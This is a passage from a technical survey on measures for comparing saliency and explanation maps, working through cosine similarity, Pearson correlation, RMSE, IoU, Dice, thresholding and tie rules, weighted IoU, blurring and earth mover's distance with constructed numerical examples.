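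*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* tested the effect of an added constant in a related problem, choosing the concept that best describes what a neuron responds to. A measure compares the neuron's activations over many images with a list of which images contain the concept. The paper then measured how reliably each measure scored correct concepts above wrong ones, using the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. Pearson correlation had the highest average across several networks and datasets, at 0.877, followed by cosine similarity at 0.867.

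They then added 1 to every activation in a network trained on bird photographs. The result for cosine similarity fell from 0.90 to 0.04, and no other measure changed. (The text of the paper gives the fall as 99.07 to 0.93 per cent, which doesn't match its own table, but both describe a collapse.)

This happens because, for a list of zeros and ones, the limit $\mu_B/q_B$ equals the square root of the share of images that contain the concept. Adding a large constant therefore gives the most common concepts the highest cosines, whatever the neuron responds to.

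*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* recommends Pearson correlation for this reason. It argues that a neuron's average activation has no functional importance, because the next layer's bias terms could absorb it. This argument doesn't apply to every saliency map. If zero means "no contribution", as in the methods that Binder and colleagues study, adding a constant to every pixel changes the map's meaning, and Pearson correlation would not detect the change. After min-max normalisation, however, zero only marks the lowest pixel, and Pearson correlation is usually the safer choice.

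One weakness of Pearson correlation is that it depends on how much empty background the maps share. Adding 96 pixels that are zero in both of the four-pixel maps leaves their cosine at 0.910 but raises their Pearson correlation from 0.788 to 0.908. As the shared background grows, both means approach zero and the correlation approaches the cosine. If the correlation starts above the cosine, adding zeros eventually lowers it. Cropping an image more tightly could therefore change the correlation between two maps even if their agreement about the object stays the same.

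Citation researchers have argued for years about which similarity measure to use. In *Similarity Measures, Author Cocitation Analysis, and Information Theory*, Leydesdorff (2005) reviews the objection by Ahlgren and colleagues that shared zeros should make two records more similar, yet can reduce their Pearson correlation. Others replied that the choice of measure makes little difference in practice, and Leydesdorff agrees that the differences are marginal. In his data, one pair of researchers has a correlation of 0.837 and a cosine of 0.904.

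Broad saliency maps can have a cosine similarity well above 0 even when they are unrelated. Two unrelated maps that each have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.3 would have an average cosine similarity of 0.64 and an average correlation of 0.

*Bridging Human and Model Attention* scales its model and gaze maps to the same sum, so they have the same mean, and it describes their Pearson correlation as depending entirely on spatial structure. The scaling does not affect the correlation.

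Normalised cross-correlation, which Dembinsky and colleagues list, refers to cosine similarity in some software and Pearson correlation in other software, so researchers who report it should state whether they subtracted the means.

### Bright pixels

Cosine similarity weights bright pixels heavily, because a value ten times as high adds a hundred times as much to the squared norm. For example, two maps of 100 pixels might share one pixel with the value 10. Each map also has 40 pixels with the value 1, none of which overlap with the other map's 40, and the remaining pixels are 0. The shared pixel contributes 10 × 10 = 100 to the numerator, and the other pixels contribute nothing. Each squared norm is 100 + 40 = 140, so the cosine is 100/140 = 0.714.

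The maps share only one of the 41 pixels that each highlights. This bright pixel holds only 20 per cent of each map's total importance, but it accounts for the whole score. If one map's bright pixel were in an empty part of the other map, the cosine would be 0.

The chance level for these maps is only 0.179, so chance does not explain the result. Pearson correlation is 0.652, so it doesn't solve the problem either. Spearman correlation is −0.61, because the 40 weaker pixels in one map overlap with those in the other less than they would if placed at random. Capping the bright pixel at 1 reduces the cosine to 1/41, or 0.024.

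A score as high as 0.714 is fair if the model's output depended mostly on the bright pixel, but misleading if that pixel is noise, such as the isolated high gradients that *SmoothGrad* reports. Reporting the cosine with and without a cap would show how much the score depends on a few pixels.

### Blank and very weak maps

The norm of a blank (all-zero) map is 0, so its cosine with any other map is 0/0, which is undefined. Some software returns an error value, and some returns 0, which can noticeably lower an average. If 10 out of 100 images have a blank map and the other 90 have a mean cosine of 0.9, the average is 0.9 when the blank maps are left out and 0.81 when they count as 0. Returning 0 also scores two blank maps as completely different, although they are identical.

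Very weak maps cause a problem that is harder to notice. If rounding errors leave values of about one millionth in a map that should be blank, their pattern affects cosine similarity as much as the pattern of a strong map would. Studies that report cosines, such as Rabbi and colleagues' work on compressed networks, can guard against this by also reporting the norms.

### Pairing cosine similarity with a distance

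Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *XU-RS*, report cosine similarity together with a measure of size. They study language models that answer medical questions with a range of probabilities for each answer, and they attribute the width of that range to the words in the question. Their method relies on random sampling, so they repeat the calculation with different sample counts and seeds to see whether the attributions agree. They compare the signed values using cosine similarity and the relative distance

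$$\frac{\lVert e-e'\rVert}{\lVert e'\rVert}$$

where e and e′ are the two sets of attributions. If e is exactly twice e′, the cosine is 1 but the relative distance is also 1, which is a large error. The distance alone, however, cannot distinguish a change of scale from a change of pattern.

For their first numerical study, Achara and colleagues required all of the following:

| Measure of agreement (median) | Required value |
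|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | at least 0.99 |
| Relative distance | at most 0.10 |
| Spearman correlation of word rankings | at least 0.95 |
| Overlap of the 20 highest-ranked words | at least 0.80 |

They call these thresholds "operational choices" for their own studies and don't offer them as general standards. The thresholds suit repeated runs of one calculation, which should give nearly the same answer. Two different explanation methods could disagree far more without either being faulty.

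The distance threshold is also stricter than the cosine threshold. For any single pair, a relative distance of at most 0.10 guarantees a cosine of at least 0.995, whereas a cosine of 0.99 allows any difference in scale. The cosine is most useful when a pair fails the distance test, because it then helps show whether the pattern changed or only the scale.

On four constructed questions, with ordinary training questions as the baseline, the median rank correlation was 0.995, but the median relative distance was 0.156, which failed the test. The words stayed in almost the same order while their values shifted. This gap may arise partly because the rankings use one magnitude per word, which Achara and colleagues compute from many signed values, while the distance uses those signed values directly.

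## What intersection over union measures

Intersection over union compares two sets of pixels and ignore the values inside them, just as Achara and colleagues' last requirement, on the overlap of the 20 highest-ranked words, does with sets of words. The rule that turns a map into a mask is therefore as much a part of the measure as the formula.

*From Formulas to Protocols* (2026), a study of scores for predicted object masks, notes that researchers choose this rule independently of the formula. The same name can therefore refer to the score at a single threshold, the best score over many thresholds, or the average over all of them.

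### Rules for making the mask

Suppose two maps of 10,000 pixels rank their pixels in the same order, so their Spearman correlation is 1. One is diffuse, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The other is peaked, with exponentially distributed values, so most are low and a few are high. Under any of the rules below, the smaller mask lies inside the larger one, so the IoU is the smaller mask's size divided by the larger's.

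| Rule | Pixels kept, diffuse map | Pixels kept, peaked map | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50% of the maximum | 50% | 0.75% | 0.015 |
| Above 15% of the maximum | 85% | 23% | 0.27 |
| Otsu's method | 50% | 20% | 0.41 |
| Top 20% | 20% | 20% | 1 |

(The first two rows assume that the peaked map's maximum is 9.8 times its mean, which is the expected value for 10,000 pixels.)

The simplest rule is a fixed threshold. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) gives 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 as common choices for maps scaled to between 0 and 1. Without that scaling, a faint map may have no pixels above the threshold, so its mask is empty. Scaling prevents this, but it also gives a non-empty mask to a map that contains only noise. Diffuse maps get very large masks with scaling, and also without it unless they are faint.

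The exact threshold also affects IoU. *Affordance2Action* (2026) compares predicted heatmaps of where a robot should act on an object with reference masks. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered the mean IoU from 28.45 to 15.77 per cent. Among the thresholds tested, 0.1 gave the highest mean IoU over images, but 0.2 gave the highest IoU computed on the pooled pixels of all images.

If both masks are empty, the IoU is 0/0, so the software needs a convention. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* counts this case as 1. *From Formulas to Protocols* counts it as 0 in a version of IoU for graded maps.

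A top-k% mask, such as the top 20 per cent that Rabbi and colleagues keep, always has the same number of pixels, so it is never empty. Maps that rank the pixels in the same order get the same mask, so a faint map gets the same mask as a strong map with the same pattern. But the mask's size no longer reflects the map. If an object covers 5 per cent of the image and the model uses nothing else, three quarters of a top-20% mask must come from the background. In a diffuse map, many values lie close to the threshold, so small changes can move pixels in and out of the mask.

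There is no agreed way to choose k. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023), which compares explanations of text classifiers, calls the choice an open question.

Otsu's method computes a separate threshold for each map. It picks the threshold that maximises the product of the share of pixels above it, the share below it, and the squared difference between the means of the two groups. Multiplying a map by a constant scales the threshold by the same factor, so a faint map again gets the same mask as a strong one. But diffuse maps get larger masks than peaked ones, as in the table.

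*Winsor-CAM*, which combines Grad-CAM maps from all the convolutional layers of a network, uses Otsu's method to threshold its heatmaps because a fixed threshold of 0.5 would assume a sigmoidal relationship in their values that may not hold. On correctly classified images, its mean IoU with object outlines was 0.468 for a DenseNet121 network, compared with 0.390 for ordinary Grad-CAM with the same masking rule. However, Winsor-CAM has a setting that limits the influence of dominant layers, and the 0.468 was obtained by using the setting with the highest IoU for each image. With one setting for all images, the best mean was 0.445.

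Other researchers search for the threshold that gives the best score. Dobiczek, Mozolewski and colleagues (2026), in *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution*, compared saliency maps of heart recordings with segments that experts had marked in 20 cases. They tried thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and kept the one with the highest Dice score, a measure closely related to IoU. They also chose the explanation method and the preprocessing this way, on the same 20 cases for which they report results. *Less is More* (2024) selects a threshold for each explanation method on held-out images, which is more careful.

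A tuned threshold can adapt to maps that are all faint, but a single threshold for every case may miss the few maps that are much fainter than the rest. For diffuse maps, the search may settle on a threshold near zero, where the mask covers the whole signal. Dobiczek and colleagues regard such a threshold as a sign that the explanation failed to single out anything.

The score may not show this failure. A mask that covers everything has an IoU equal to the share of the signal that the experts marked. If they marked 40 per cent, the mask would get an IoU of 0.40 and a Dice score of 0.57. The best configuration in the heart study had a mean IoU of 0.40 and a mean Dice score of 0.56, so readers need to know how much the experts marked before they can judge these numbers.

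The last rule makes the mask the same size as the reference. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* uses simulated power signals, so the points that contain a disturbance are known exactly. If there are L such points, it keeps the L highest values of the map. Every map, however faint or diffuse, therefore gets a mask of L points, and the score measures only whether the map ranks the right points highest.

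The rule can't separate good maps from bad ones when the reference mask covers nearly the whole signal. For 8 of the 15 types of disturbance, almost every method reached an IoU of about 0.997 because the disturbance filled most of the signal. If a disturbance covers 99.85 per cent of the signal, any two masks of that size overlap almost completely, so even a random map scores 0.997. The study therefore also reports averages for the other seven types alone. The rule also needs a reference mask, which doesn't exist when a researcher compares two methods or two models.

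### Overlap, chance and size

For masks of equal size, the IoU follows directly from the fraction o of pixels that they share. If each mask has m pixels, the intersection has om pixels and the union has 2m − om, so

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{o}{2-o}$$

Masks that share half their pixels therefore score only 0.333. To reach an IoU of 0.5, they must share two thirds.

The same formula gives the IoU expected by chance. If two unrelated masks each cover a fraction p of the image, then on average a fraction p of each mask's pixels also lie in the other, so their IoU is about p/(2 − p).

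| Fraction of pixels shared, or share of the image covered by unrelated masks | IoU |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.026 |
| 20% | 0.111 |
| 50% | 0.333 |
| 80% | 0.667 |
| 90% | 0.818 |

This approximation works well for large masks. For the top two pixels of the four-pixel maps A and B, it gives 0.333, below the exact average of 0.389. The IoU rises faster as the overlap grows, so arrangements with more overlap than average raise the average IoU more than those with less overlap lower it. Smooth maps have a similar problem because they contain few independent pixels.

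An IoU of 0.15 is six times the chance level for top-5% masks, but barely above it for top-20% masks. The mean IoU between LIME maps of the original and compressed networks was lowest for MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0 in Rabbi and colleagues' study, at 0.128 to 0.168. Masks with these scores share roughly 23 to 29 per cent of their pixels, while unrelated top-20% masks would share 20 per cent. The true chance level could be higher, for example if LIME tends to select large patches in both networks.

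When the masks cover different shares p and q of the image, the chance level is about pq/(p + q − pq). The difference in size also limits the highest possible score. The intersection cannot be larger than the smaller mask, and the union cannot be smaller than the larger mask, so

$$\text{IoU} \leq \frac{\text{size of the smaller mask}}{\text{size of the larger mask}}$$

A mask that lies wholly inside another four times its size scores 0.25. This could easily happen if one method draws a broad blob over a dog and another marks only its face. Two equal-sized masks that share 40 per cent of their pixels also score 0.25, although they disagree about where most of the important pixels are.

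The limit on size is sometimes useful. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* gives the example of a neuron that responds to only the three pets among six pictures of animals. The description "animal" covers every picture that activates the neuron, so it gets a perfect score from a measure that only checks for missed pictures. Its IoU is 0.5, because it also covers the three pictures that don't activate the neuron. For saliency maps, the limit is appropriate if a broader highlight counts as a worse explanation. It is misleading if the highlighted regions differ in size only because one map has a coarser resolution or a lower threshold.

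### The Dice score

The Dice score, also called F1, divides twice the intersection by the sum of the two mask sizes. That sum equals the union plus the intersection, because it counts the shared pixels twice. Dividing the numerator and the denominator by the union gives

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,\text{IoU}}{1+\text{IoU}}$$

Dice is never lower than IoU, and the gap is largest in the middle of the range, where an IoU of 0.333 corresponds to a Dice score of 0.5. For masks of equal size, Dice is the fraction of each mask's pixels that are also in the other. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) calls this fraction feature agreement when it compares the top k features from two explanation methods. So a paper that reports "80 per cent agreement" and one that reports an IoU of 0.667 may have found the same overlap.

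Dice and IoU rank individual pairs of masks in the same order, but their averages over several images can rank methods differently. Suppose one method has an IoU of 1 on the first image and 0 on the second, while another has 0.4 on both. The first has the higher mean IoU (0.5 against 0.4), but the second has the higher mean Dice score (0.57 against 0.5), because Dice favours consistent, moderate overlap more than IoU does.

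The effect is small in the results from Dobiczek and colleagues. Their abnormal cases had a mean Dice score of 0.59, which converts to an IoU of 0.42, but the mean IoU was 0.44. For the normal cases, where the averages were much less uncertain, the converted value matches the reported IoU of 0.36.

### What the mask leaves out

IoU does not depend on how important each pixel inside the mask is. One map might put 90 per cent of its total importance on a single pixel while another spreads it evenly over a region. If both masks consist of the same region, the IoU is 1. It is also 1 if the maps rank the pixels inside that region in opposite orders.

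Thresholding a map sets every value below the threshold to zero. If a classifier uses a dog's head and, slightly less, its collar, a top-5% mask may contain only the head. A second model that ignores the collar would then get the same mask. The lost information seems to matter in practice. In the neuron test from *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, IoU averaged 0.814, compared with 0.877 for Pearson correlation and 0.867 for cosine similarity. The paper attributes the gap to the information that masks discard and to how hard it is to find one threshold that suits every neuron.

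A mask based on absolute values also discards signs. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* ranks features by absolute value, but it also uses sign agreement, which counts only the top features that have the same sign in both explanations. Its rank agreement measure requires the same rank, so it takes into account their order within the mask.

However, ignoring intensity makes top-k% masks robust to outliers. An extreme pixel that would dominate cosine similarity or distort min-max normalisation counts as only one pixel in the mask.

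### Ties

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* defines a top-k% mask by a threshold that exactly k per cent of the values reach or exceed. Such a threshold may not exist when many values are equal, as in Grad-CAM and LIME maps.

Grad-CAM's zeros can cause large errors. Suppose two Grad-CAM maps of 10,000 pixels each have 500 pixels above zero. These pixels are in the lower half of the image in both maps, but they don't overlap. A top-20% mask needs 2,000 pixels, so it must add 1,500 of the 9,500 zeros. Common ways to do this lead to completely different scores:

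| Treatment of the zeros | IoU |
|---|---|
| Leave them all out | 0 |
| Pick 1,500 at random for each map | 0.11 |
| Pick the first 1,500, starting from the top row | 0.60 |
| Keep every value at or above the 80th percentile, which is zero | 1 |

Both masks contain the same 1,500 irrelevant pixels at the top of the image, and these pixels account for the entire IoU of 0.60. A researcher could easily miss this because 0.60 looks plausible.

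Enlarging a map can also create ties. Nearest-neighbour interpolation from 7 × 7 to 224 × 224 pixels turns a Grad-CAM map into 49 blocks of 1,024 equal pixels. The top 20 per cent is 10,035 pixels, or nine whole blocks and about 80 per cent of a tenth block. Bilinear interpolation avoids most of these ties, but pixels whose neighbouring cells are all zero remain tied at zero.

Ties within a LIME patch can also change the score. Suppose the two most important patches cover 12 and 15 per cent of the image, and two maps rank them in opposite orders. One top-20% mask contains all of the first patch and about half of the second, while the other contains all of the second and less than half of the first. If the software picks the pixels within a patch in the same order each time, the IoU is 0.48, whereas it would be 1 if both masks kept both patches whole.

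In the power study, LIME groups the signal into features 16 points wide. If a disturbance is shorter than 16 points and LIME ranks the correct group highest, the mask still contains only some of that group's tied points, and the score depends on which ones the software picks.

Fixed thresholds and Otsu's method treat equal values alike, so they never split a patch, but the mask's size can vary. Researchers who prefer top-k% masks can keep or drop each group of tied pixels whole and report the resulting mask sizes. For Grad-CAM, it would also help to report how many images have fewer than k% of their pixels above zero.

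### Several thresholds

Computing the IoU at many thresholds reduces the dependence on any single one. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* uses 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 and takes the area under the resulting curve. The result still depends on the range and spacing of the thresholds and on how the maps are scaled.

The area also has a different scale from an ordinary IoU. The formula integrates over a range of width 0.9 and doesn't divide by that width, so a perfect match at every threshold scores 0.9. The study reports the percentage difference between this area and the IoU at a single threshold, so a map with the same IoU at every threshold would appear to lose 10 per cent.

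Averaging over thresholds also penalises graded maps when the reference is a mask. Suppose a map is zero outside an object and its values inside are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A threshold of 0.7 keeps 30 per cent of the object, so the IoU is 0.3. The average over all thresholds is 0.5, whereas a map with the value 1 everywhere inside the object and 0 outside would score 1.

*From Formulas to Protocols* distinguishes between the mean IoU over thresholds, which reflects robustness, and the maximum, which reflects the best case. The maximum has the same problems as a tuned threshold. With top-k% masks, the IoU expected by chance is p/(2 − p), where p = k/100. Because this level changes with k, showing the full IoU curve next to the chance curve is more informative than reporting an average.

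### IoU without a threshold

Another option is to drop the mask and use the saliency values directly. The weighted IoU replaces the intersection with the smaller value at each pixel and the union with the larger value:

$$\text{wIoU}(A,B) = \frac{\sum_i \min(a_i,b_i)}{\sum_i \max(a_i,b_i)}$$

For masks of zeros and ones, the weighted IoU equals the ordinary IoU, and *Unveiling the Human-like Similarities of Automatic Facial Expression Recognition* (2024) applies the formula to such masks. *Quantifying the Consistency and Characterizing the Confidence of Coronal Holes* (2023) applies it to graded maps of how confidently an algorithm detects dark regions on the sun. For the four-pixel maps A and B, the minima sum to 1.1 and the maxima to 1.7, so the weighted IoU is 0.647. The ordinary IoU was 0, 2/3 or 1, depending on the threshold.

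The weighted version has no ties to break, but it requires non-negative values and is sensitive to scale. *Deep Learning Estimation of Absorbed Dose for Nuclear Medicine Diagnostics* (2018), which uses the same formula for radiation doses, notes that it equals 1 only if the two arrays are identical and falls when their amplitudes differ. This sensitivity makes sense for doses, which have units. For saliency maps on arbitrary scales, halving every value in one of two identical maps would reduce the score from 1 to 0.5.

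A faint background has an even larger effect. If a 10,000-pixel map is 1 in a 100-pixel hot spot and 0 elsewhere, adding 0.1 to every pixel produces a map whose weighted IoU with the original is only 0.09. The chance level can also be high. It is 0.5 for unrelated maps with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 0.33 for unrelated maps with exponentially distributed values.

Scaling both maps to unit sum removes the dependence on overall scale. If s is the sum of the minima after this scaling, the sum of the maxima is 2 − s, so the weighted IoU is s/(2 − s). This has the same form as the relation for masks of equal size. Because s/(2 − s) increases with s, the weighted IoU ranks pairs of maps in the same order as the sum of minima, which the study of object affordances uses on its own.

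Papers also use other formulas under similar names. *Jaccard Metric Losses* (2023) describes a "soft Jaccard" that computes the intersection as the sum of the products $a_i b_i$, and the union as the sum of both maps minus that intersection. This works for masks, but a graded map scores below 1 against an identical copy. For example, a map with the value 0.5 everywhere scores 0.333. *Attention IoU* (2025) also multiplies the values at each pixel, but it scales both maps to unit sum and builds the union from their average, so identical maps score 1. The products give bright pixels a large influence on the score, as in cosine similarity.

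## Constructed pairs on which the three measures disagree

For some pairs of maps, any one of RMSE, cosine similarity and IoU determines the other two, so the three measures must agree. Small constructed examples show when the measures can disagree, and by how much.

### When the measures must agree

Squaring the difference at each pixel and adding up over all n pixels gives the squared norm of A, plus the squared norm of B, minus twice the sum of products. That sum of products is the numerator of cosine similarity, so

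$$n\,\text{RMSE}^2 = \lVert A\rVert^2+\lVert B\rVert^2-2\,\lVert A\rVert\,\lVert B\rVert\cos(A,B)$$

For the four-pixel maps from the first section, the right-hand side is 1.01 + 0.69 − 1.52 = 0.18, which is four times their mean squared error of 0.045.

If both maps have unit norm, this reduces to 2(1 − cosine). RMSE and cosine similarity then always rank pairs of maps in the same order. The same is true of any set of pairs that share the same two norms, whatever those are. To see what happens otherwise, it helps to rearrange the formula:

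$$n\,\text{RMSE}^2 = \big(\lVert A\rVert-\lVert B\rVert\big)^2+2\,\lVert A\rVert\,\lVert B\rVert\,\big(1-\cos(A,B)\big)$$

The first term is the error from a difference in length, which cosine similarity ignores, and the second is the error from a difference in direction.

IoU joins in when both maps are masks of the same size. If each mask has m pixels and they share a fraction o of them, the cosine is o, the IoU is o/(2 − o), and the RMSE is

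$$\text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{2m(1-o)}{n}}$$

Once the mask sizes are fixed, all three measures depend only on the overlap o, so reporting a second measure for such masks adds no information.

Masks of different sizes have different norms, which is enough to make the three measures disagree. Take a 10-pixel mask inside a 40-pixel mask, in an image of 100 pixels. The cosine is 0.5, the IoU is 0.25 and the RMSE is 0.548. Two 10-pixel masks with no pixel in common have a cosine and an IoU of 0, but their RMSE is 0.447, so by RMSE they are the closer pair.

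With graded maps, the measures can also disagree because the maps share a background that raises the cosine similarity, or because they contain gradations that the mask discards.

### Five pairs of maps

Each map below has 100 pixels, and the background is 0 unless stated otherwise. The masks keep the top 10 per cent of pixels, except for maps with a single hot pixel, where they keep the top 1 per cent.

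| Pair | RMSE | Cosine | IoU | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimmed copy: ten pixels at 1; the same ten at 0.1 | 0.285 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Raised background: ten pixels at 1; the same map with a background of 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.555 | 1 | 1 |
| Separate spots: background of 0.5 in both maps, ten pixels at 1 in different places | 0.224 | 0.923 | 0 | −0.11 |
| Swapped near-ties: ten pixels at 1.00 and ten at 0.99; the same twenty with the two groups swapped | 0.0045 | 0.99995 | 0 | 0.9999 |
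| Single hot pixels: one pixel at 1 in each map, in different places | 0.141 | 0 | 0 | −0.01 |

RMSE and IoU rank these pairs in opposite orders of agreement. The three pairs with the lowest RMSE all have an IoU of 0, and the two pairs with the highest RMSE both have an IoU of 1.

In the dimmed copy, ten pixels are each off by 0.9, so the mean squared error is 10 × 0.81/100 = 0.081 and the RMSE is about 0.285. All of this error comes from the difference in vector length. A blank map would have an RMSE of 0.316 against the original, which is only slightly worse, even though the dimmed copy highlights exactly the right pixels. Whether that is fair depends on whether the values have units, as they did in the earlier example of a compressed network.

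Raising the background to 0.5 gives 90 pixels an error of 0.5, for an RMSE of 0.474. This is worse than the score for the blank map, and even worse than the 0.447 for a map with a clean background and all ten hot pixels in the wrong place. The cosine also drops, because the background makes up 22.5 of the second map's squared norm of 32.5. Only the IoU and the Pearson correlation show that the hot spots are identical.

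With separate spots, the background raises the cosine, as in the earlier example of a shared background. The 80 pixels that are background in both maps supply 20 of the 30 units in the sum of products. The cosine of 0.923 is high, but it is slightly below the chance level for these values, 0.931. The RMSE of 0.224 is also slightly worse than the value of about 0.21 expected from shuffling the pixels of one map. An author who reported only RMSE and cosine similarity could easily present two unrelated explanations as a good match.

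The IoU is misleading for the swapped near-ties. Twenty pixels differ by only 0.01, which no one could see in a heatmap, but the cutoff between tenth and eleventh place falls between the two groups. Each mask keeps the ten pixels that the other discards, so the IoU is 0. If the masks keep the top 20 per cent instead, the IoU is 1.

The opposite case is just as easy to construct. Suppose two maps highlight the same ten pixels, each with a value of 1 in one pixel and 0.01 in the other nine, but the brightest pixel is different in each map. The top-10% masks are identical, so the IoU is 1, while the cosine similarity is 0.02.

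The two maps each have a single hot pixel, in different places, so cosine similarity and IoU are both 0. Yet the RMSE is half that of the dimmed copy, because the maps differ at only two of their 100 pixels.

Rescaling the maps first resolves some of these conflicts:

| Pair | RMSE after min-max | Cosine after min-max | RMSE after unit norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimmed copy | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Raised background | 0 | 1 | 0.094 |
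| Separate spots | 0.447 | 0 | 0.039 |
| Swapped near-ties | 0.0045 | 0.99995 | 0.0010 |
| Single hot pixels | 0.141 | 0 | 0.141 |

Min-max normalisation makes all three measures agree on the dimmed copy, the raised background and the separate spots, but only because these maps have no outliers. Unit-norm normalisation makes RMSE agree with cosine similarity, as the identity implies, but the separate spots still look like a close match. Neither method helps with the near-ties, since rescaling doesn't change which ten pixels rank highest.

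### Hot spots that move

On other pairs, the three measures agree but don't account for an important difference, the distance between two separate hot spots. This is because all three compare each pixel only with the pixel at the same position in the other map.

Suppose a 224 × 224 map has the value 1 inside a 20 × 20 pixel square and 0 elsewhere, and a second map has the same square shifted to the right. Each map's mask covers its square.

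| Shift in pixels | RMSE | Cosine | IoU | Cosine after blurring | Earth mover's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.96 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.089 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.83 | 10 |
| 20 | 0.126 | 0 | 0 | 0.48 | 20 |
| 40 | 0.126 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 40 |
| 150 | 0.126 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 150 |

The scores get worse with every pixel of shift until the squares stop overlapping at 20 pixels, and then stay the same. Moving the square by only a quarter of its width lowers the IoU from 1 to 0.6.

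Such shifts occur in real saliency maps. In *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026) computed gradient maps for weather-forecasting neural networks before and after adding noise to the input. The important regions moved to nearby places rather than only changing in brightness. In the illustrated example, the prediction changed by only about 1 per cent.

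Essafouri and colleagues attribute part of this to max pooling, which passes on only the largest value in each small window of a layer. The gradient flows back to the position of that value, so it moves if noise makes a neighbouring value the largest. A study that measured the stability of these maps with cosine similarity could therefore report a collapse in stability when the highlighted region had moved only a short way. The evidence comes from weather models, though. Such shifts would spoil a pixel-by-pixel average of noisy maps, yet they acknowledge that this kind of averaging has worked well on ordinary images.

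### Blurring

One remedy is to blur both maps before comparing them, so that nearby hot spots can overlap. The blurred column in the table uses a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 10 pixels. The cosine at a shift of 20 pixels rises from 0 to 0.48, and it can now be used to distinguish that shift from one of 40 pixels.

The width of the blur determines the range over which distance affects the cosine. At a shift of 150 pixels, the cosine is still 0. With a standard deviation of 20 pixels, the cosine at a shift of 20 pixels would be 0.79, but two small features 20 pixels apart would also start to merge.

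Researchers who study human gaze have a principled way to choose the blur width. In *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) compared measures for maps that predict where people look. They blurred each recorded gaze point with a standard deviation of one degree of visual angle, about 35 pixels in their set-up. That is roughly the area a person sees sharply, and it also allows for errors in the eye tracker. Explanation maps have no equivalent of eye-tracker error, so the choice of width is more arbitrary for them.

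It also matters whether both maps start with a similar blur. For two Gaussian hot spots with the same centre and standard deviations s and t, the cosine is 2st/(s² + t²). If one is three times as wide as the other, the cosine is only 0.6 despite the shared centre. Comparing a coarse Grad-CAM map with a blurred gradient map could produce this mismatch.

Blurring also lowers the RMSE of misplaced hot spots, from 0.126 to 0.061 for the squares 150 pixels apart. It barely raises IoU if the masks stay the same size. At a shift of 20 pixels, masks of the 400 highest pixels still have an IoU of only about 0.02 after the blur. With masks of the top 5 per cent of pixels, the IoU would be about 0.4.

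### Earth mover's distance

Earth mover's distance, also called the Wasserstein distance, measures how far the importance in one map would have to travel to turn it into the other. Scale both maps to unit sum, and think of one as piles of earth and the other as holes of the same total volume. Let $f_{ij}$ be the amount moved from pixel i to pixel j, and $d_{ij}$ the distance between them. Then

$$\text{EMD}(A,B)=\min_{f}\sum_{i,j} f_{ij}\,d_{ij}$$

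where the amounts leaving pixel i must add up to $a_i$ and the amounts arriving at pixel j must add up to $b_j$. The result is an average distance in pixels. For the shifted square, the cheapest plan moves everything straight across, so the score equals the shift.

Unit-sum scaling removes overall brightness, so the dimmed copy has a distance of 0. *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth* (2023), which credits the measure to Rubner and colleagues, uses a version that can account for brightness by adding a penalty. The penalty is the difference between the two maps' totals multiplied by the largest distance between pixels in the image. For the dimmed copy, arranged as a 10 × 10 image, the totals are 10 and 1 and the largest distance is 12.7 pixels, so the penalty is about 115. Bylinskii and colleagues use the same formula but scale the maps to unit sum first, which makes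 the penalty zero.

A background also distorts earth mover's distance. In the map with the raised background, 82 per cent of the importance lies outside the hot spot, and all of it has to move. The maps with separate spots share so much background that only 9 per cent has to move, so their distance can't exceed 1.2 pixels even if the spots lie in opposite corners. Subtracting the minimum from each map before scaling would solve both problems. The swapped near-ties don't need this correction, since their distance is at most 0.064 pixels.

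Several studies apply the measure to explanations. *On the effects of emulated quantum layers on CNN performance and explainability* (2026) compares maps from two kinds of network trained on medical images. It produces the maps with SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and keeps only the positive values, so evidence against the class has no effect on the score. It interprets the measure's upper bound as the score for uncorrelated or opposite maps. That seems inaccurate for unrelated maps, because two maps reach the maximum only if all their importance lies in opposite corners. Two unrelated maps that both spread importance over the whole image would be much closer than that.

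Other studies measure the distance from a map to a mask of pixels known to matter. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) divides this distance by the largest distance between any two pixels and subtracts the result from 1, so higher is better. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) does the same division but doesn't subtract, so lower is better. Both papers call their score EMD, so an EMD of 0.9 would be good in the first and bad in the second.

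Dividing by the largest distance also makes scores look high. On the scale used by *XAI-TRIS*, the square that moved 20 pixels would score 0.94, and the one that moved 150 pixels would still score 0.52. The distance would be easier to interpret in pixels or as a multiple of the object's width.

A correct map may also score badly if the model uses only some of the pixels in the mask. Suppose the mask contains two equal regions 100 pixels apart and the model relies on one of them. A map that highlights only that region has a distance of about 50 pixels, because half of the importance must move to the other region. For this reason, *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* also reports the share of importance that falls outside the mask, which would be 0 here.

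*Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) combines blurring with earth mover's distance. It starts from points that annotators placed on the distinctive parts of an object, blurs them into a smooth map, and removes anything outside the object's outline. It then computes the earth mover's distance from the model's map to this one. The blur turns a few isolated points into regions of plausible size, and the distance is smaller for a near miss than for a distant one.

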